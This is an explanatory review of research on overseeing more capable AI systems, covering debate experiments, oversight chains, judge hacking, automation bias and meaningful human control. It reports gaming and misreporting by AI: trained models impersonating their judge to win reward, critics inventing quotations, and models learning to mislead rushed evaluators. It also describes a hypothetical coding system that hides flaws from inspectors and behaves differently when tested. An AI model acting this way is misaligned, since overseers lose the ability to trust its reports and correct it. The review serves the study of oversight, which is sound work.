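The last column allows for whatever number of intermediate overseers works best. Debate looks far better than the other games, but its judge chooses between two answers and would be right half the time by guessing. None of the games comes near the 95% that the online shop wanted from its manager.

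These figures are also projections. The tested models spanned only 274 points of general capability, so a 400-point gap is wider than any tested. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest hiding models did little better than break even against the weakest inspectors, so the 10% figure depends on extending the fitted lines. The hiding models' line rose only because stronger models more often produced a flaw that worked. That rate cannot exceed 100%, so the line must eventually level off unless stronger models also learn to hide flaws better.

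### Chains of overseers

A weak overseer might manage a much stronger system through a chain of models. A trusted model checks one slightly more capable than itself, and if that model passes, it becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight*. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances for each step.

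Suppose both players' ratings rise by one point for each point of general capability. Let Δ be the gap between the first overseer and the final system, n the number of links, and h the overseer's *head start*, which is how far it outrates an equally capable opponent at the game. The chance that the chain works is then

P(n) = [1 + 10^((Δ/n − h)/400)]⁻ⁿ.

For a gap of 1,000 points, this gives the following results.

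| Head start h | One link | Two links | Five links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 400 | 3% | 13% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 90% | 95% |

An overseer with no head start is the weaker player at every link, and adding links only adds chances to fail. With a large head start, it can win each link easily, and the best chain uses steps of about 174 points (400/ln 10). Each further 400 points of head start then lets the chain cover roughly ten times the gap with the same overall chance of success. The model therefore implies that designers should look for kinds of checking that favor the overseer, such as tasks where a hidden flaw is hard to make and easy to find.

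If developers had to run an oversight chain that succeeds 95% of the time for each new generation of systems, and a single failure were permanent, the chance of having avoided failure would drop below half after 14 generations.

The formula assumes that capability is a single number and that links succeed or fail independently. Engels and colleagues warn that dependence between links could compound errors or reduce them. The formula also makes the large assumption that a system that loses one game can be trusted to referee the next. Finding the flaw that a model planted in one program does not show that the model will honestly inspect other programs. The models in these games deceived because they were told to, and a system that had learned deception over long training might do it better.

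### When a critic helps a weaker judge

The 2024 study did not explain why debate helps some judges and not others when nothing is hidden from them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a partial answer. A stronger model wrote a solution to a programming or visual logic problem, and a second copy of it, the critic, agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison, the judge heard only the first copy defend its solution.

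Judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right solutions with how well they identify wrong ones, so a judge who approves everything scores badly even if most solutions are right.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Stronger model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Points gained from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | +14.0 |
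| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% | 13% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% | 29% | +15.7 |

The size of the gap does not explain the gains. The pairs in the first two rows have almost the same gap in solving ability, but only one judge benefited. With a simpler prompt, that judge's gain fell to 7.3 points, still far more than chance would produce.

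Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. The gpt-oss judge met neither condition. Among its correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, it had checked the solution itself in 82% of cases when it heard only the author, but in 31% when it also heard a critic, as it started summarizing the disagreement instead of investigating it. All three judges that benefited from debate checked in at least 91% of cases with a critic present, and they approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions.

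Later rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so the whole gain came from the critic's opening statement. Replacing the critic with a second defender did not close the difference on the programming tasks. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that, with only five pairs of models, the explanation is a well-supported guess.

If it is right, a wider gap helps with one condition, because a more capable critic is more likely to know something the judge doesn't, but it may hurt with the other by making the critic's objections harder to check. The shop manager could test a warning about simultaneous refunds, but a warning she couldn't test would help her no more than the critic helped the gpt-oss judge.

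### Training against a fixed judge

None of these judges assessed a system that had trained against them. A reliable judge may become unreliable once a system trains on its verdicts.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured this on competition mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Reward hacking here means judge hacking, and RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class against a weaker, fixed judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge voted eight times on each solution without seeing the correct answer, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement.

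Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert remarks posing as the judge, or to declare the problem flawed. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions impersonated the judge. Meanwhile, the judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that received whatever share of the reward the author lost. The judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the model's accuracy stayed stable. The best accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the difference. The researchers consider the stability more important than this gain, since developers without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

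Debate worked only with a limit on the critic's length. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach the players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them.

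They then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fifty words. Without a critic, the model hacked this judge faster. Adding a critic helped, and letting the author reply helped more, raising accuracy almost to the level the stronger judge had reached with only a critic. But the arguments disappointed the researchers. The critic bluffed, inventing quotations and claiming that the author had misread the problem, and the author responded with capital letters and accusations.

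Debate's accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training, and the researchers do not know why. In a separate test, a critic rewarded for persuading the judge of the truth learned only slowly, although it could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or too inconsistent, for the critic to learn much.

### What sets the pace of judge hacking

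Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asks whether judge hacking depends on the gap between the judge and the model in training or on how good the judge is. Because the two usually change together, he paired two small models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) with judges of different families and sizes (0.6 to 8 billion parameters). All 12 pairings used school arithmetic problems.

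He measured the damage by how many wrong solutions got past the judge. If d₀ is the judge's catch rate before training and d its catch rate later, his measure is equivalent to

(d₀ − d) / d₀,

the fraction of the original catch rate that the judge has lost.

The gap did not set the pace of decline in these two pairings, since the judge with the larger lead over its model declined faster. That judge, with 3 billion parameters, lost half its catch rate to the 0.5-billion model after about 26 training steps. A 7-billion judge with a smaller lead over the 1.5-billion model lasted about 90 steps. Late in training, the first judge's catch rate had fallen from 74% to 14% and the second's from 78% to 46%.

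Across the 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right from wrong solutions at the start lost less. The correlation between starting skill and loss was −0.69, with a plausible range of −0.94 to −0.14, while the correlation between the gap and loss was −0.30 and could easily be zero. But the difference between the two correlations was not clear enough for Wang to say which factor explained the losses. Size alone did not protect a judge, since three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from different families, lost 37%, 67% and 85% of their catch rates against the same model.

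The trained models did not get noticeably better at arithmetic on new problems. In one example, a 1.5-billion-parameter model set out every step correctly but added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer.

Nearly all of these judges were more capable than the models they judged, whereas scalable oversight is meant for the reverse case. The only judge smaller than the model it judged solved problems about as well as that model did. Each pairing had only two to four runs. Claude Opus 5.5 did all the computing and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction. The result is best read as a warning that a fixed judge, even one that starts out ahead, can lose most of its ability to catch errors.

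### Which ceiling the curves fit

A human overseer does not become more capable each time a developer releases a new system. If she works without help, her results therefore depend on how the overseen system's performance changes as it becomes more capable. The overseer's own performance curve matters only if she has assistants that improve. The overseen system's curve was flat in Debate and nearly flat in Wargames, as one would hope if human understanding set no ceiling. It rose in Mafia and Backdoor Code, where an overseer who stayed the same would fall behind.

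In Engels and colleagues' debates, judges' ratings rose with capability on three of four sets of questions. On the fourth, both judges' and debaters' ratings stayed mostly flat as capability increased. Engels and colleagues used a straight-line model, which could not have shown gains tapering off gradually.

Wang's results look most like a hard ceiling, since each judge's losses levelled off at a point that seemed to depend on the judge. But his judges had no assistants, so we can't tell whether help would have raised that point. The weakened judge in the debate training experiment did have help, and an extra round of argument made up for most of its weakness, so at that level of weakness the judge's unaided ability was not yet a hard limit.

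It is harder to tell why accuracy levelled off at 74.7%. That could be the highest accuracy this judge can support, or the cause could be the word limit or training one model as both author and critic. Experimenters could test this by keeping the same judge and training stronger critics against it. If accuracy stayed the same with each stronger critic, the judge would be the likely limit.

Applying any of these curves to people overseeing systems more capable than human experts requires several untested assumptions. The largest gap in the rating experiments was between models in use in early 2025. The training experiments used mathematics, where someone can check the final answer. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and debaters have similar designs and training, and that a person facing a superhuman system may fail in different ways.

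## When assistance replaces the overseer's judgement

Studies that use models as judges cannot show how people behave when an assistant gives them an answer. The shop manager can test a warning about simultaneous refunds herself, but if the reviewing system just reports that the code is safe, she can only accept or reject that verdict. Most real assistance combines information the overseer can check with verdicts like this, so the quality of her oversight depends heavily on which she uses.

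### Court filings with the evidence marked

If a person sued for a debt does not respond, an American court can issue a default judgment for the plaintiff. In the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so usually nobody points out flaws in the plaintiff's papers. Court staff have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements.

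Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for this work, described in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. For each requirement, a language model copies the relevant passages from the filings. A program searches the original documents for each passage and discards any it cannot find. The model then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and explains why, citing the remaining passages and linking to the page each came from.

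The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, randomly gave some the assistant, and had each student review twelve cases. Students with the assistant were right about each requirement 5.3 percentage points more often on average (a relative gain of 6.0%) and took 25.9% less time.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant | Errors avoided | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
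| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 62% | 30% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 48% | 31% |
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is in time | 78% | 87% | 88% | 47% | 34% |
| Chain of owners of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 44% | 18% |
| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 5% | 24% |

The first three error reductions are too large to be due to chance, but the last two could be. Each of the first three requirements makes a reviewer search many pages for one fact, and reading a cited date is much quicker than finding it. The law also already defined sufficient evidence, and the students knew how to recognise it. The chain of owners takes more reasoning once the reviewer has the documents, and the assistant saved less time on it.

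These conditions don't hold for the shop manager, who could not read a line quoted from the refund code. Even in court, a quotation cannot show whether another page contradicts it.

The students' accuracy does not prove that they checked the assistant's recommendations. On the date of last payment, a student who accepted every recommendation would have been right 87% of the time, and the students were right 88% of the time. Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. If so, they must also have overturned nearly as many correct recommendations, or their accuracy would have been well above the assistant's. They also accepted some wrong recommendations on cases that unassisted students judged correctly. No group saw the recommendations without the citations, so the experiment cannot show how much the citations contributed.

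Eleven of the reviews had a defect serious enough to rule out judgment. With the assistant, the catch rate on these rose from 73% to 82%, a difference of one case, and the false alarm rate fell from 18% to 9%. By the odds rule, a student's approval cut the odds of such a defect to a third of their earlier value without the assistant and to a fifth with it. The court itself had done worse. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had a defect of this kind and the court rejected none on these requirements, so its approval was no evidence against such a defect.

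### Critics and summaries

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write critiques of code. The critic found more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. They could reject false reports because each report was a specific claim about specific code.

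A summary, such as the manager's one-page report, offers less to check. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting of a legal complaint cut reading time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries of the same kind of document improved neither speed nor quality.

What an overseer can check also depends on what developers release. *Autonomous Research Agents* examined 24 AI research systems and found that 83% came with their code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

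### People and AI systems together

Automation bias leads to errors of omission and errors of commission. In an error of omission, the overseer misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. The manager makes this error if she never looks for a leak because the report mentions none. In an error of commission, the overseer follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. The manager makes this error if she approves the code even though a test refund left a card number in the open file.

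*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 to find out how much such errors reduce performance overall. It compared people working with an AI system against people alone and against whichever did better alone, the people or the system. It measured effects with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

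People working with AI systems did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). If results follow a bell curve, the second figure puts the average combination at about the 41st percentile of results for the better one alone.

| Combination compared with the better of the two alone | g |
|---|---|
| All experiments, 2020 to 2023 | −0.23 |
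| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (could be zero) |
| Where people alone beat the AI system | +0.46 |
| Where the AI system alone beat people | −0.54 |
| Generative AI only, 2026 analysis | −0.35 |

The last row comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, which covers experiments with generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier analysis. The trend in between is less clear, since Recchia and colleagues note that the 2024 analysis shows no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023. The newer estimate is based on 171 results. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

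For oversight, the important rows are the two that depend on who is better alone. Suppose the overseer sees recommendations that are right with probability A. She corrects a share k of the wrong ones and overturns a share o of the right ones. Her accuracy is then

A + (1 − A)k − A·o,

which beats the assistant's accuracy only if k/o is greater than A/(1 − A). If the assistant is right 73% of the time, she has to overturn its wrong answers at 2.7 times the rate at which she overturns its right ones. If it is right 99% of the time, she has to do so at 99 times the rate. A person who cannot tell the two apart has k = o and lowers the accuracy of any assistant that is right more than half the time.

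One set of experiments in the 2024 analysis shows both outcomes with an AI system that was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the system, which was worse than the system alone. On bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the system, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the system.

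An overseer can fail this test and still be worth having, because accuracy counts every mistake equally. If a wrong approval leaks card numbers and a wrong rejection wastes an afternoon, the shop may accept more rejections of good code. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) list three ways for oversight to succeed: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and, most demanding, doing better than either party alone. They also warn that overseers can introduce new errors.

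Designers often add explanations, hoping they will help overseers spot mistakes. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed how well human-AI combinations performed. Worledge and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations made people follow wrong recommendations more often, and studies in which explanations that pointed people to relevant evidence reduced this over-reliance. A language model's explanation also may not describe the reasoning that produced its answer.

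The 2026 analysis does link explanations to larger gains over people working alone. The two results are compatible because an explanation that persuades people to follow a good system more often will raise their accuracy even if it never helps them notice an error.

### Training on human approval

In most of these experiments, the AI systems were not rewarded according to the overseer's verdict. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judged the outputs of models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a *reward model* that imitates human ratings scores the outputs. Some of the models answered questions about long stories and argued for their answers. Thirty-five hired readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the story. Other models wrote programs, and ten students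 had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general user preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 points while correctness barely changed. In the first row, readers choosing between two answers ended up doing worse than chance. The share of wrong programs that the programmers caught fell from about 70% to 52%, although they spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests. They had relied on running a few simple tests and looking for familiar mistakes. After training, the wrong programs contained fewer of these mistakes, were harder to read and often passed every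 test the programmers wrote.

For a while this was the standard evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, then examined the code and found that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions had no answer in what remained. The reward model was never given the story at all. When they reran the general-preference version with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer grew at the expense of correctness. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not rerun the human tests. When they restored the cuts but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but the misleading pattern did not return, so the cuts may not be the whole explanation.

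The original researchers reply, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that many companies shorten inputs this way. They also say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who lack time to check long documents.

The evaluators' error rates still show that such outputs can fool people in a hurry, but they are now weak evidence that ordinary training produces them. However, a reward model that never sees the story is in much the same position as an overseer who cannot read the code. It can only reward an argument for sounding right. When the rerun gave the reward model the story, truthful arguments earned higher rewards.

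*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides more evidence of this tendency. It reports that training on human feedback raised the share of responses with top satisfaction ratings by 48%, to more than 80%. On a marketplace test, the training also made four kinds of misleading language more frequent, including unverified claims.

### A judge who hears only AI arguments

An AI system may also win approval simply because it is more persuasive than anyone the overseer has met. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people to be persuaded. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The AI systems moved their ratings 8.2 points further than random members of the public did, 5.9 points further than professional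 canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who had picked the topics and prepared for about eight hours. In the fourth, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence and the AI system by 21.3 pence.

The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to the debaters' length and speed, the systems did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The unrestricted systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted ones.

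Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated (r = 0.05) with whether participants felt the partner had made things up.

Five to ten months later, the initial 12.9-point shift had shrunk to 1.9 points, but the manager's approval takes effect the same day.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not set AI systems against each other, and their participants judged contested policies, which have no answer key. A simple model shows how opposition could help. Suppose an argument moves a judge p points towards whichever answer it defends, plus another t points if that answer is true. A lone adviser moves her p + t points towards a true answer or p points towards a false one. If p is large, she ends up close to the answer the adviser defends. If two equally skilled advisers defend opposing answers, one of them true, their p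 points cancel and she moves t points towards the truth.

So opposed arguments can remove the advantage of sheer persuasiveness, but t depends on what the judge can tell apart. If true and false claims sound alike to her, t is zero and the debate does not help her. An opponent can raise t by exposing a false claim in a way she can check. That fits the experiments with human judges, in which debate moved people towards the truth on balance while a single adviser could move them either way. But those debates were short. If each side made 37 claims, a judge would have 74 to sort through, and volume might again matter more than accuracy. The arguments also fail to cancel if one debater is much more skilled than the other, or if both leave out the same fact.

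### Making deference harder

One remedy is to have the overseer record her own judgement before she sees the assistant's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that people relied less on wrong advice when the design made them think first, for instance by deciding before the advice appeared, but they liked those designs least. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that veterinary radiologists who wrote down a provisional reading of each X-ray before seeing an AI system's reading agreed with the system less often, whether it was right or wrong. Judging first can therefore raise both k and o, and with a very accurate assistant even a small rise in o can outweigh the benefit of a higher k. The recorded judgements do let an organisation estimate both numbers, provided that it later learns the right answers.

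Requiring an overseer to give reasons is meant to make her feel answerable for her decision. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), people showed less automation bias when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. A written reason is a weaker requirement, because an overseer can copy the assistant's explanation. The shop could instead ask the manager for something the assistant did not give her, such as the result of a refund she tested herself.

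Feedback may help people learn when to trust an assistant. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that most of the research lacked features that help people learn. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in studies where participants were told how their decisions turned out, though the finding is tentative. The manager would get no such feedback about a leak that nobody notices.

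Dividing the work between people and AI systems avoids some deference. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned them separate parts of a task in advance. The average gain over the better of the two working alone was g = 0.22, but the true gain could easily be zero. The 2026 analysis also found better results when the work was divided, but it cannot show that the division caused them. In the shop, the manager could decide whether the refund policy is fair and leave the search for leaks to the reviewing system and automatic tests. She would no longer have to pretend to judge the code, but no person would be checking it for leaks.

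## Meaningful human control and the understanding it requires

If the shop manager leaves the search for leaks to machines and judges only whether the refund policy is fair, she may no longer control the code, depending on what control requires. Diplomats, philosophers and lawyers have argued about this since 2013 under the term *meaningful human control*, the standard that people must have more than a nominal role in what an automated system does. Nearly every version of the standard requires some human understanding, but the versions differ on who must understand, when and how much.

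### From a weapons campaign to a list of conditions

The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in a 2013 report on autonomous weapons by Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons policy. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that the person operating such a weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where.

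Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, lists the report's three elements of control in an essay for the Modern War Institute. The *information* element covers what the operator and the attack's planners need to know: the target area, the mission's aims, the weapon's effects, and why the system suggested a particular object as a target. The *action* element requires a human operator to take a positive action to start the attack. The *accountability* element makes the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answerable for its outcome.

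An operator needs to understand why a system suggested a target before the weapon fires. If the system combines thousands of weak signals, there may be no explanation she could follow in the time available.

Roff and Moyes (2016) developed the phrase into something closer to a theory in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for diplomats in Geneva. They started from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses "fire" in response to a computer prompt, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have control in any substantive sense.

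Roff and Moyes argued that people have more control over a technology if it is predictable, reliable and transparent, and if its users have accurate information about the outcome they want, the technology and the context. People must also be able to act and intervene in time, and must be accountable for the result. The time available can range from picoseconds to days, and Roff and Moyes accept that another system may intervene when a process is too fast for any human.

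In war, Roff and Moyes place control with the commander who decides on each attack. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to take constant care to protect civilians. They infer from this that the law calls for human judgement on each attack. A general's order to clear a region would therefore not be enough, and a weapon could not move from one attack to the next without a human order.

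The commander has to be able to predict what the weapon will do. This is harder when the weapon is less predictable, its surroundings are more complex, or it operates over a larger area or for longer. She can therefore regain some control by reducing the area and the time, without learning how the weapon works. For example, she has a fair idea of what it might hit in ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea, but not in a week over a city.

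### Tracking and tracing

Neither list explains why these conditions amount to control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven looked for an explanation in the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued in 1998 that a person is responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is her own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may know that he ought to help an injured person in the street but be unable to go out, because the process that governs his behaviour does not respond to that reason.

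Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to machines by treating an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act. They derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

*Tracking* means that the system responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The word comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if her belief would have been different had the facts been different. Suppose a man watching a tennis final leaves the room. While he is away, rain stops play and the broadcaster switches to last year's final. He returns, sees Federer win and concludes that Federer is this year's champion. Federer does go on to win this year's match, so the belief is true, but the man would have believed it even if Federer had lost, so on Nozick's theory he does not know it.

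For a weapon, the relevant fact might be whether there are children at the target. Tracking then requires that

- if children were present, the system would register them;
- if no children were present, the system would not register any.

The system's behaviour must also follow its commander's reasons, and change if they change. If she would not attack a place with children in it, the system must hold its fire there. These conditions resemble requirements for a high catch rate and a low false alarm rate, but they apply to the system's own behaviour instead of a reviewer's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that no system will respond perfectly to reasons, and leave people to set a threshold for each purpose.

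A system can appear to track a reason while following something else. In one example, an image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies very well. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect snow, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

*Tracing* means that the system's behaviour leads back to proper understanding in at least one person who designs or uses it. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects its use may have, and must also understand that others may legitimately hold her responsible. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his choice to drink. In the same way, the understanding that tracing requires can come long before the system acts.

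However, one person must have all of this understanding. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits very well but think the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. Each group has only half of the required understanding, so the weapon is not under meaningful human control.

Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, listed many things a general should consider before sending out an autonomous weapon, including its range and accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the general's staff could switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy could take it over. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can assess all this merely because a procedure tells them to.

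### When nobody understands the output

Tracking doesn't require anyone to understand a particular output. Suppose the shop's reasons include never exposing card numbers and never paying a refund twice, and the coding system would have changed any draft that did either. Then the six thousand lines track the shop's reasons, even though no one at the shop can say why any line is there. The definition allows any number of layers of software between a person and the effects. The reasons can come from the operator, designers, legislators or others along the chain.

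The condition does require that someone be able to demonstrate and verify the system's responsiveness. Operators can do this for a system slightly more capable than they are by varying the circumstances and watching what happens. The shop's engineers could ask for code in a hundred situations where a careless programmer would leak card numbers, and inspect the results.

If the system were far more capable than the engineers, they could test only the situations they think of. The coding system might have learned to keep card numbers out of only the files that engineers usually inspect, which is the equivalent of looking for snow. Its test results would then match those of a system that really protects card numbers. If it could also tell tests from real work, more tests of this kind would not help.

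There may also be relevant reasons that nobody recognises as relevant. A superhuman plan for a national electricity grid, for example, might have a side effect that no engineer could foresee. People would have to know about the side effect to check whether the system had taken it into account. A very capable system could therefore satisfy the tracking condition without anyone being able to establish that it does.

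Tracing is harder to satisfy because it requires someone who can understand the system's capabilities and the possible effects of using it. If a system is more capable than every expert, nobody can list every action it might attempt. But its possible effects also depend on where people use it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists. The car could still be under meaningful human control if it drove in lanes that pedestrians and cyclists can't enter.

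The shop could do something similar by giving the coding system no access to real card numbers and testing its code in isolation. An engineer could then understand the worst the system might do during that work, even if he understood none of its output. The protection would end when the shop used the code for real payments, because the code would then handle real card numbers.

### What the overseer herself has to know

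Tracing can be satisfied by a designer or a commander who is nowhere near the system when it acts. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask instead what the person doing the overseeing needs. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and give four conditions for doing it effectively:

- *causal power*: she can change what the system does or what follows from it;
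- *epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation, including which risks there are and what would reduce them;
- *self-control*: she can choose an action and carry it out;
- *fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk.

This theory treats causal power, epistemic access and self-control as conditions for both moral responsibility and effective oversight. Its summary is "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions".

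Epistemic access can be partial. Sterz and colleagues count it as effective oversight when a worker sees that a factory robot is about to crush a colleague and hits the stop button by reflex. The worker knows nothing about the robot's software, but can see the danger and knows that the button will end it. A split-second decision can therefore be well informed if the danger is visible.

The shop manager can reject the code, nothing prevents her from doing so, and she wants to protect her customers, but she lacks epistemic access to the leak. On this account, she is not an effective overseer for leaks and is not morally responsible for missing one. That changes if an assistant names the file that holds the card numbers and she opens it.

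The theory does not specify how much knowledge is enough. An overseer has sufficient epistemic access if she knows enough to achieve her objectives, so we can't tell whether her knowledge was sufficient until we find out whether she achieved them. Sterz and colleagues say that effectiveness comes in degrees, that different situations require different degrees of it, and that they left the definition vague on purpose. One way to make it definite would be to require overseers to catch a set share of deliberately planted errors.

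### Vague, redundant or unfair

The most common complaint about meaningful human control is that nobody knows what "meaningful" means. Roff and Moyes reply that the word was always a placeholder, used to signal to policymakers that they still have to define the control they want. A placeholder can help get governments to negotiate, but it also lets them agree on a phrase while disagreeing about the cases that matter.

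Trabucco objects that Article 36's three elements add little to existing law. The law of armed conflict already requires the information they call for. Requiring a positive human action for each strike removes the speed that makes an autonomous weapon useful. Accountability comes after the attack, so it doesn't affect how the weapon behaves. She also says that the law doesn't explicitly require human control, only that any weapon or method comply with existing obligations.

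Her point about information is the strongest. But the duties in existing law apply to each "attack", and Roff and Moyes note that nobody has defined how large or how long an attack may be. A military could describe a month of strikes across a region as one attack and have a commander give a single informed approval for all of them. A separate requirement of human control would make this harder to do.

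Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven address accountability by requiring that somebody understand her responsibility *before* the system acts, so that she has a reason to prevent harm. Whether this works depends on human behaviour, and they cite concerns that relying on computers can weaken the sense of responsibility.

Trabucco would look for control at every stage of a weapon's life. She imagines a drone that asks for permission to strike a vehicle that is about to enter a residential area. With one second left, the drone fires before the operator has decided, and six noncombatants die. Trabucco thinks asking whether the operator had control is the wrong question. Developers had set the limits of the drone's behaviour, and a planner had authorised it to strike in remote areas. Trabucco suggests control may also have been present, or missing, in those decisions.

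Spreading control over more people makes it easier to find some human judgement behind any outcome, but harder to tell whether there was enough. Trabucco doesn't claim that the stages add up to meaningful human control. The developer and the planner could each have decided carefully while knowing nothing about the people in that vehicle.

A different objection is that the standard gives people blame without power. If an organisation adds a human approval step mainly so that somebody is accountable, it may create what Elish called a moral crumple zone. Sterz and colleagues' theory implies that such blame is misplaced, since a person without causal power or knowledge is not responsible. Overseers may sense this themselves. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on drone oversight, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable about what was happening and less causally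 linked to a crash than those who had a choice.

Fear of blame can also make oversight worse. Sterz and colleagues point out that someone who has to file a report whenever she overrules a system may stop overruling it. The manager might then approve code she doubts, because an approval needs no explanation.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as many of those used in hiring. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to

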